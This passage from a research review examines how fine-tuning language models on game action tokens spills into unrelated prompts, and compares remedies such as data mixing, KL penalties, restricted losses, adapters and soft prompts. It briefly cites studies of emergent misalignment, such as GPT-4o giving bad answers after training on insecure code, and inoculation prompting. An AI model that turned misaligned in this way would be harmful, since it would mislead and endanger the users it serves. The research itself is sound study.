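*Actions as Language* comes closer, because it compares two models that differ only in how they write numbers. Hancock and colleagues had Gemini describe robot recordings in words, then trained Gemma-3-12B-IT with low-rank adapters to write a subtask, then a movement plan, then the movements as lists of ordinary numbers. For the control, they replaced the digits 0 to 9 in those lists with Gemma's ten least likely tokens.

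Both versions kept most of the original model's ability to answer questions about pictures. On the 11 benchmarks scored out of 100, the original model averages 63.9, the control 58.0 and the plain-number version 59.6. Hancock and colleagues therefore attribute most of this retention to the low-rank adapters. The 85% retention mentioned earlier is not by itself good evidence that plain language helps.

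The gap between the two versions comes almost entirely from ChartQA, a test about charts, on which the control scored 41.8 and the plain-number version 58.3. Without ChartQA, both average about 60. Many answers about charts are numbers, so the control may have scored lower because of token spillover, writing reserved tokens in place of digits. Reading its replies would settle this, but the paper gives only scores. The control also did worse on MME, a benchmark with a different scale.

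The choice of tokens made more difference to the robot's behavior. The plain-number version and the control did about equally well on simple tasks. When told to pick up the item above a picture of Ash Ketchum, a cartoon character absent from the robot data, the plain-number version succeeded in 60% of 30 trials and the control in 30%. Hancock concludes in *From Vision-Language Models to Robot Control* (2026) that how a model represents actions helps connect its general knowledge to what the robot does.

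Plain language has its own drawbacks. Relabeling the recordings cost about $900, and the robot took a median of 6.1 seconds to generate each set of movements. The descriptions covered only the gripper and movement from place to place, not rotation.

### A small share of ordinary text

Another remedy leaves the task alone and adds examples of ordinary answers. Let $s$ be their share of the training data, and $c$ the overlap between ordinary prompts and the trained ones. Let $u$ be the probability that the model still gives to illegal answers on the trained prompts, and $q$ the combined probability of the action tokens on ordinary prompts. In the output-layer account, the task examples push the action tokens up on ordinary prompts in proportion to $(1-s)\,c\,u$, and the added examples push them down in proportion to $s\,q$. The two balance when

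$$q = \frac{(1-s)\,c\,u}{s}$$

With $c = 0.6$ and a 1% share, $q$ would be about 59% when $u$ is 1%, but only 0.6% when $u$ falls to 0.01%. Once the model has learned the format, the upward push almost disappears while the correction continues. Even a small share might therefore be enough eventually, though trained tokens could still spread to other prompts early in training. The calculation assumes that the added examples resemble the prompts at risk.

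The best-known measurements concern ordinary text. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, fine-tuned models of 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on 12 kinds of text, from emails to mathematics, and mixed in between 0% and 5% of the original pretraining data. They tracked the loss on pretraining text, which rises as a model forgets, and found that it follows

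$$L_{\text{after}} = L_{\text{before}} + A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\big((1+Bp)N\big)^{\alpha}} + E$$

where $D$ is the number of fine-tuning tokens, $N$ the size of the model and $p$ the share of pretraining data. The other letters are constants that depend on the kind of text. $B$ measures how much the mixing helps, and it is large. With the fitted constants, a share of 1% shrinks the middle term by about 96% for mathematics, which is very unlike the pretraining data, and by about half for Wikipedia.

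In one run, the 1% share was only about 600,000 tokens. It barely changed the best loss on the new text, though the models took more steps to reach it. When fine-tuning data was scarce, some mixing improved the result. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) likewise found that the right amount of general data lowered the loss on the target data.

Reinforcement learning may involve more of a trade-off. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) describes adding pretraining text to runs that already mixed worked solutions with the model's own attempts. The added text had about a tenth as many tokens as the worked solutions. It lowered the loss on general text in all eight set-ups, but scores on general benchmarks changed by less than 0.7 points, and reasoning got worse in most comparisons.

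Developers who control pretraining can include some of the data they want the model to retain. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that a model trained on music data retained more of what it had learned after later fine-tuning on chemistry if pretraining had included some of the music data. However, with the total amount of music data fixed, moving some of it into pretraining made the model worse at music before the chemistry training began.

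Mixing general data into a robot model's training does not always preserve its other abilities. In Hancock and colleagues' comparison, the robot model π0.5 scored below 30 on all 11 picture benchmarks that are scored out of 100, although its developers had trained it on both robot and general data. According to *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026), recovering lost abilities by mixing data takes large-scale training on knowledge that the original model already had.

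Loss on general text is a poor substitute for counting stray action tokens. Very little web text looks like a short question followed by "Do not explain. Your answer:", so a model could answer every such question with "action1" and its average loss would hardly change. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, data mixing also made internal traces fainter, but measuring those traces can't replace counting stray tokens either.

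### Look-alike prompts with different answers

Prompts that closely resemble the training prompts but call for ordinary answers should correct the model more efficiently than random text. An added example pushes a stray token down in proportion to the probability the model gives that token there, and the correction spreads according to overlap. Suppose a passage of web text gives "action1" a probability of 0.1% and has an overlap of 0.1 with the train question. Its correction there is proportional to 0.0001. A look-alike prompt with a probability of 50% and an overlap of 0.9 contributes 0.45, or 4,500 times as much. (These numbers are invented.)

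Look-alikes also change what the model learns. If a game prompt and a question about train times both end in "Your answer:", but only the game calls for an action token, the updates along their shared features tend to cancel. The remaining updates are along the features that differ, such as the table of points. For the "action1" model, useful look-alikes would include the train question, a table of points followed by a request to add them up, and a game prompt that asks for a summary.

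Some results on other behaviors support this. Murray and colleagues tested look-alikes directly, with a stock reply in place of an action token. They reduced Tülu 3's wrong denials by adding questions about real inventions to the training data. Kovalenko and Redchych traced their models' extra tool calls to training data that lacked look-alikes needing no tool.

Dubiński and colleagues' work on insecure code shows that adding unrelated examples can fall short. GPT-4o trained on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary conversations behaved well in ordinary formats, but still gave bad answers when asked for a Python string. Look-alike examples may also fall short, because the model may tie the behavior to whatever feature still separates them from the examples that teach it. In the same team's recipe experiment, the subject of fish became the trigger.

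Murray and colleagues did not compare their added questions with an equal amount of random text, and Bethune and colleagues used no look-alikes, so the size of the advantage is uncertain, particularly for action tokens. A fair test would give both kinds of data the same share and count stray tokens on both new look-alikes and ordinary requests. The main work is writing the examples and checking their answers, though a developer can generate many of them by changing the final request in existing prompts.

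Worked examples inside the training prompts may help in a similar way, as the label-trained models of Yang and colleagues suggested.

### Reasoning before the action

When a model must answer immediately, fine-tuning trains only the first few tokens of the reply. If the model writes its reasoning first, the reply begins with ordinary words, and the action token comes after text about the situation. The model is then less likely to begin its answer to an unrelated question with "action1". It could still add an action token at the end, much as Hewitt and colleagues' math models ended ordinary answers with four hash marks and a number.

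An and Du trained Qwen3-4B to reason about a moral dilemma and then choose option A or B. They first taught it the format, then used reinforcement learning on 119 dilemmas on which utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics did not all agree. The model earned 3 points for choosing the action that fitted the target theory, lost 1 for choosing the other, and lost 3 for an unclear decision. It could earn up to 2 more points for using words from a list associated with the theory in its reasoning.

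On 50 new dilemmas, the utilitarian model's alignment score rose from 0.207 to 0.964. The deontological model's score rose from 0.207 to 0.657 halfway through training and then declined, while the virtue ethics model did not improve on its starting score of 0.586. The scores come from applying a softmax to each theory's rate of agreement, which is between 0 and 1, so they are not percentages of correct choices. An ordinary softmax over three such rates could not exceed 0.58, so the calculation must have magnified the differences between them to produce a score of 0.964.

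The study shows that a model trained to reason can carry its choices over to new dilemmas in the same format. An and Du trained no model to answer without reasoning, so it is unclear whether the reasoning was responsible. They also selected the best version of each model by its score on the test dilemmas, which makes the results look somewhat better than they would on dilemmas not used for the selection.

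Part of the gain could come from models simply learning to favor "B". In the dataset's evaluation scenarios, option A fitted deontology 74.7% of the time but utilitarianism only 58.5%, so where the two theories disagree, B is more often the utilitarian choice. A model that favored B would therefore look more utilitarian. Reversing the options would reveal this habit, but An and Du report no such test. They also did not give the models unrelated prompts, so they measured neither kind of spillover.

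Reasoning also makes every reply longer and slower, and it does not reliably prevent learned habits. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, the model trained to reason before calling a tool made up tools far more often than the one trained to call tools directly.

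## Which choices of objective and trainable parameters reduce it?

A developer can also keep the training data and change how the model learns from it, by changing what the loss penalizes, using rewards instead of example answers, or training only some of the weights. These choices affect how much of the answer format and of the preference between answers ends up in weights that every prompt uses.

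### Where to apply the KL penalty

Developers usually compute the KL penalty only on the training prompts. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma2 models to play tic-tac-toe and to choose among buttons with unknown payoffs. They deducted 5 points for a reply without a valid action and computed the KL penalty only on the same game prompts.

On those prompts the penalty works against the reward for legal answers, but it is usually too weak to stop the model from learning the format. Suppose the base model's legal answers to a game prompt have a total probability of $s$. A proof by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, implies that any model that always answers legally has a KL divergence from the base model of at least

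$$\log \frac{1}{s}$$

If $s$ is 10%, the minimum is 2.3. With $\beta = 0.2$, the starting value in the "action1" experiment, the resulting penalty is less than half a point, whereas an illegal answer in that experiment scored 6 points less than the worst move in the game.

A KL penalty on the training prompts has no direct effect on other prompts. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with and without this penalty. Both versions made similar gains and lost similar amounts on other tasks, except when Llama models were trained to follow instructions.

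A developer can instead compute the penalty on a separate set of ordinary prompts, $G$:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim G}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x))\big]$$

At each position, the penalty pushes the logits in proportion to $p_{\text{ref}} - p_\theta$. If fine-tuning has raised the probability of "action1" on a recipe request from almost zero to 5%, the penalty pushes "action1" down with a strength of about 0.05 and raises the words it displaced. On average, this is the same update as training on replies written by the base model, so the penalty is closely related to mixing in ordinary text. It is less noisy than training on one sampled reply because it compares whole distributions.

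*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested this arrangement in a preliminary experiment, training Qwen3-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect its own answers. The task loss covered only those predictions, and the KL penalty covered general conversations from the public WildChat collection. The model's behavior on ordinary prompts stayed essentially unchanged. This is encouraging for action tokens, where the task loss also falls on a narrow kind of answer. As with mixed-in text, the penalty would probably protect look-alike prompts better if $G$ included some of them.

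*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) trains a behavior on prompts with one prefix and uses the penalty to hold the model to its original answers on prompts with another. This reduced the behavior's spread to other contexts and largely preserved or strengthened it in the trained one. Training on saved replies from the original model had a similar effect, as the formula predicts.

*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favorable result for a KL penalty on neutral prompts. The researchers compared ways to teach a model one trait while suppressing another that appeared in the same training data. In one of their nine setups, they trained a model on reckless sports advice in French, aiming to teach it to speak French without making it misaligned. The KL penalty had the worst overall results of the existing methods they tested, even when they picked the best of three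 strengths for each setup.

The penalty did badly there because it discourages all changes outside the training task, including the wanted ones. This is not a drawback for token spillover, since "action1" does not belong in a recipe. But a developer who hopes that cooperation will carry over to new situations could lose some of that generalization, especially if $G$ contains prompts that offer choices.

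### Scoring only the legal answers

The usual supervised loss compares the right answer with every token in the vocabulary. A restricted loss compares it only with the other legal answers. If $A$ is the set of legal tokens, the model's probabilities become

$$q(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{u \in A} e^{z_u}}$$

and the loss is $-\log q(y)$. The gradient is $q(y) - 1$ for the right token's logit, $q(v)$ for each other legal token's, and zero for the rest of the vocabulary. Since the values of $q$ add up to 1, the gradients on the legal logits add up to zero.

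Suppose the action tokens $a$ and $b$ each start with a probability of 0.1%, and $a$ is right. The ordinary loss pushes $a$ up by 0.999 and barely moves $b$, while the restricted loss pushes $a$ up by 0.5 and $b$ down by 0.5. When training changes only the output layer, the restricted loss also produces equal and opposite changes to the two tokens on every other prompt, so they can't rise together.

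Restricted training can still spread a preference for one token to other prompts. In the earlier example, training raised both action tokens by 10 logits relative to "Paris", and together they had 98% of the probability on a new prompt with an overlap of 0.9. Suppose restricted training instead raises $a$ by 5 logits and lowers $b$ by 5 on the game prompt, leaving $a$ 10 logits above $b$. On the new prompt, $a$ then rises by 4.5 logits and finishes 1.5 below "Paris", with a probability of about 18%, which is much better but still a serious fault. If the right answers are balanced between the tokens, most of this change also cancels.

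The cancellation partly extends to changes in the hidden state. With two legal tokens, the restricted loss pushes the final hidden state along $w_a - w_b$. A shift in that direction changes the sum of the two logits in proportion to

$$(w_a + w_b) \cdot (w_a - w_b) = \|w_a\|^2 - \|w_b\|^2$$

which is zero when the two vectors have the same length. Earlier layers may turn the same weight change into different shifts on different prompts, so this is not a guarantee for the whole network.

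The restricted loss has another advantage for names like "action1", which Gemma splits into two tokens. At the first position, "action" is the only legal token, so its restricted probability is already 1 and only the digit contributes to the gradient.

Aissi and colleagues come close to testing this idea. Their agents chose only among permitted actions and kept their accuracy on household questions. But without a count of stray action names, the results don't show whether the predicted benefit occurs in practice.

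A model trained with its output restricted to legal answers has not learned to give them unaided, so the deployed software must apply the same restriction to game prompts and leave it off for other prompts. The restriction can also hide unwanted behavior, such as a refusal or a threat, which is partly why Tennant and colleagues avoided it.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) also avoided it. Its Gemma agents answered with single tokens, such as "C" for cooperate and "D" for defect, and were penalized for any other token. A penalty like this, or Schmied and colleagues' 5-point one, keeps illegal answers visible during training. But while illegal answers are common, it also rewards every legal answer for being legal, which restores the shared push toward legal answers that the restricted loss removes.

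A compromise is to train with the restricted loss but monitor the model's unrestricted output. The unrestricted logits are still available, so the developer can track the total probability of legal answers and read a sample of replies generated without the restriction.

### Examples or rewards?

Reinforcement learning generally reduces a model's earlier abilities less than supervised fine-tuning does. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with each method on math, science questions and tool use, trying dozens of settings per method. The reinforcement learning used no KL penalty. As the models trained by reinforcement learning improved at the new task, their scores on six unrelated benchmarks hardly changed. The supervised models improved only with a drop in their scores on those benchmarks.

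Chen and colleagues found the same pattern. The table shows changes in percentage points, including the average performance loss on tasks outside training. A negative loss is a slight improvement. IFEval tests instruction following, MMLU tests general knowledge, and Countdown tests arithmetic.

| Model | Training task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | Reinforcement: gain | Reinforcement: loss elsewhere |
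|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Both teams attribute the difference to the fact that reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers. Chen and colleagues got much of the same benefit from supervised training by having the model write new answers at the start of each pass and training on the correct ones.

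Shenfeld and colleagues argue that a task usually has many good solutions, and that reinforcement learning tends towards the one closest to the base model in KL divergence. They examined this in a small network that classified handwritten digits as odd or even, where any digit of the right parity counted as a correct answer. KL divergence from the base model on this task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 71% in their language models. When they calculated which correct labels were closest to the base model and used them for supervised training on the digit task, the network forgot even less than it did under reinforcement learning. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, this link between KL divergence and forgetting did not always hold.

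If this explanation is right, reinforcement learning should have little advantage when the only good answer is a particular action token. Suppose token $y$ earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0. The average push on the logits is then

$$\sum_v p(v)\,r(v)\,(e_v - p) = p(y)\,(e_y - p)$$

The reinforcement learning gradient is the supervised gradient multiplied by $p(y)$, the probability of the right answer. Reinforcement learning therefore moves the model in the same direction, toward the only solution, but more slowly while the right answer is rare. If both action tokens earn the same reward, it can keep the base model's split between them, but it still has to move all the probability onto those two tokens.

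*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also supports this, using a theoretical model of tasks where each answer has several correct wordings, such as "4" and "four". In the model, supervised training copies the teacher's preferred wording, which can damage answers to earlier tasks. Reinforcement learning avoids this damage because it rewards all correct wordings equally. In simulations that averaged over many prompts, the gap between the methods vanished when the teacher had no preferred wording. A bare action token has only one wording, so this cause of the gap is absent.

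The "action1" experiment fits this reasoning, since its models were trained with reinforcement learning and still showed choice spillover. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) has the most relevant supervised experiment. It trained models on 3,981 moves in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, with the answers "up", "down", "left" and "right". The test prompts renamed the moves, for example by saying that 1 meant up and 2 meant down. Success on these prompts soon fell to nearly zero.

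To find out why, Lin and colleagues kept the renamed prompts but scored the replies as if the old names still applied. Success rates rose almost to their level on the training prompts. The models could still solve the puzzles, but they answered with their trained tokens instead of the numbers the prompt required. This is very close to token spillover, although the prompt mentioned the old words to explain the new ones.

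When Lin and colleagues gave the moves random names in each training example, supervised models performed much better with new names. Supervised training that combined varied prompts with worked reasoning matched or beat reinforcement learning on their benchmarks, although earlier research had treated this kind of over-fitting as a weakness of supervised training. Keeping the model close to its starting point also helped, but less than varying the names, and it sometimes made the model slightly worse at the task. For action tokens, varying the names may therefore matter more than switching to reinforcement learning.

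Reinforcement learning can also cause forgetting. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, collected the successful answers from reinforcement learning runs and trained fresh copies of the models on them, either in their original order or shuffled. In all six settings, the original order made the model lose more of the ability it had shown earlier in training. A small Llama model learning to program lost 12.4 points with the original order and 4.3 with the shuffled order. In reinforcement learning, the model's changing behavior determines which answers it learns from next, so the training data shifts even when the prompts stay the same.

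Replaying earlier successes during reinforcement learning reduced this forgetting. In a game with action tokens, however, the successes are action tokens, so replaying them might protect the model's play but would not protect its ordinary answers.

### Smaller changes to the model

A lower learning rate can reduce forgetting, but the model may learn the target task less well. When Chen and colleagues cut the learning rate for supervised training to a tenth, the models forgot less but scored lower on the target task than at the original rate, even with ten passes over the data instead of two.

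Stopping early has a similar drawback, because models tend to learn the format before the task. A version of mT5 saved before it began answering trivia questions with its task labels would probably have been poor at the task.

Stopping training early may work better with a chat model. In the Sokoban experiment, most replies to renamed prompts were valid at first, and success on those prompts typically rose briefly before collapsing. A developer could look for a checkpoint from that period, but would have to test prompts outside the training format, because accuracy on the training format would not reveal the collapse.

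The size of the weight change does not reliably predict how much a model forgets. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) reports that supervised training changes the weights far more than reinforcement learning does, and proposes that these larger changes overwrite what the model learned from reinforcement learning. But in Shenfeld and colleagues' digit experiment, measures of weight change explained only 34% to 58% of the variation in forgetting, and some large changes caused much less forgetting than some small ones.

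This also limits what low-rank adapters can do. An adapter of rank 1, the smallest possible, changes a layer's output from $W_0 a$ to

$$W_0 a + b\,(k \cdot a)$$

where $b$ and $k$ are trainable vectors and $a$ is the layer's input. If the inputs from all prompts share a component along $k$, the adapter adds nearly the same multiple of $b$ to every one of them. That is a shared offset, and if it points towards the action tokens, it raises them everywhere. Even the smallest adapter therefore has enough capacity for token spillover.

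Garcia Segura and colleagues used rank-2 adapters to teach their agents to play, and Kovalenko and Redchych's models made needless tool calls after training with adapters. But Hancock and colleagues credit adapters with preserving most of their robot model's ability to answer questions. Adapters may be better at protecting a model's knowledge than at keeping trained tokens out of its replies. To check this, a developer could train one copy of a model with an adapter and another by updating all its weights, bring both to the same accuracy on the game, and count the stray tokens each produces.

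### Moving the format into a removable part

The remedy that Wang and colleagues propose for format specialization uses a *soft prompt*, a series of trainable vectors that the software places before the text of the real prompt. Training has two stages:

1. Freeze the model and train only the soft prompt, which here consists of 100 vectors, for up to 5,000 steps.
2. Freeze the soft prompt, leave it attached, and train the model itself for up to 1,000 steps.

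The soft prompt learns most of the format in the first stage. By the second stage, the model already answers "True" or "False" when the soft prompt is attached, so its own weights only need to learn which answer is right. After training, the operator attaches the soft prompt for tasks with the trained format and removes it for everything else.

The table shows results for mT5. RTE is the sentence-pair task used for training. The other tests gave one worked example in each prompt.

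| Training method | RTE | TriviaQA | Web Questions | XSum summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.65 | 17.58 | 9.70 | 6.41 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 92.06 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Two stages | 92.78 | 17.64 | 11.07 | 7.02 |
| Soft prompt and model trained together | 90.97 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Model trained with a random, fixed soft prompt | 92.06 | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Model trained with a worked example in each prompt | 90.97 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

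The two-stage method kept the model's ability to answer trivia questions without hurting performance on the training task. The difference between 92.78 and 92.06 on the RTE test is only two of its 277 questions, so the methods effectively tied. Translation recovered less well. With four worked examples, the English-to-German score was 8.83 before fine-tuning, 3.69 after two-stage training, and zero after standard fine-tuning.

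The last three rows show that the order of training matters. When the soft prompt and the model trained together, both could learn the format. A random soft prompt did not produce the format, so the model's weights had to learn it. A worked example in ordinary language apparently was not enough either, although it might work better with a chat model that follows instructions well.

The method also worked when the trained answers were the letters A to D, which are even closer to action tokens. Standard fine-tuning on OpenbookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, reduced the average score on eight other tasks from 17.52 to zero. The two-stage method kept that average at 17.40 and answered 81.6% of the science questions correctly, compared with 77.2% for standard fine-tuning.

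If the developer needs only the trained task, the first stage may be enough. The soft prompt alone scored 91.34% on RTE, answering four fewer questions correctly than the full method, and removing it restores the original model exactly. It did noticeably worse on the science questions, scoring 73.6%.

When Wang and colleagues trained a model on English-to-French translation, using a low-rank adapter instead of a soft prompt as the removable part in the first stage led to a TriviaQA score of about 5 rather than 13.63. With either part, the second stage still trains the choice between answers into the model's permanent weights, so the method should reduce token spillover more than choice spillover.

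Inoculation prompting, which two research groups introduced in 2025, applies a similar principle using ordinary words. A temporary instruction accounts for the unwanted behavior, so training has less reason to change the weights. Riché and colleagues cite a 75% to 90% reduction in emergent misalignment when Anthropic researchers used it in production reinforcement learning. For the "action1" model, the training prompts could begin with an instruction to answer every message with "action1" or "action2". Inoculation works best when the instruction reliably produces the behavior before training, and most chat models could follow this one.

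The main danger is that other prompts can bring the behavior back, which Kwon and colleagues studied. Riché and colleagues found that even prompts negating the original instruction could do so. A user who wrote "Don't answer with action1 or action2" might then get those answers.

Their alternative, the *inoculation adapter*, replaces the instruction with a low-rank adapter. They train this adapter to produce the unwanted trait, freeze it and keep it attached while a separate adapter learns the task, and then discard it. The basic version created fewer and weaker triggers than inoculation prompting. It also worked for traits that no prompt could produce, such as writing in a cipher the model did not know. Results varied widely between setups, so the size of its overall advantage is uncertain. For action tokens, discarding the adapter could also remove the model's ability to give legal answers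 in the game, so the operator might have to reattach it for the game.

The simplest option is to put all the training into one adapter and load it only for its own task. Other requests go to the unchanged base model, so the fine-tuning cannot affect them unless the software that decides when to load the adapter makes a mistake. If this software wrongly sends one in 1,000 ordinary requests to the adapter, and the adapter answers half of those with an action token, a service with a million ordinary requests a day will give 500 wrong answers a day.

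Switching adapters is easy when a separate program sends the game prompts, but harder when a user moves between the game and other subjects in one conversation. It doesn't prevent choice spillover in new games, because the software will correctly load the adapter for those. Turning the adapter off also removes any wanted generalization, such as greater cooperation in everyday requests.
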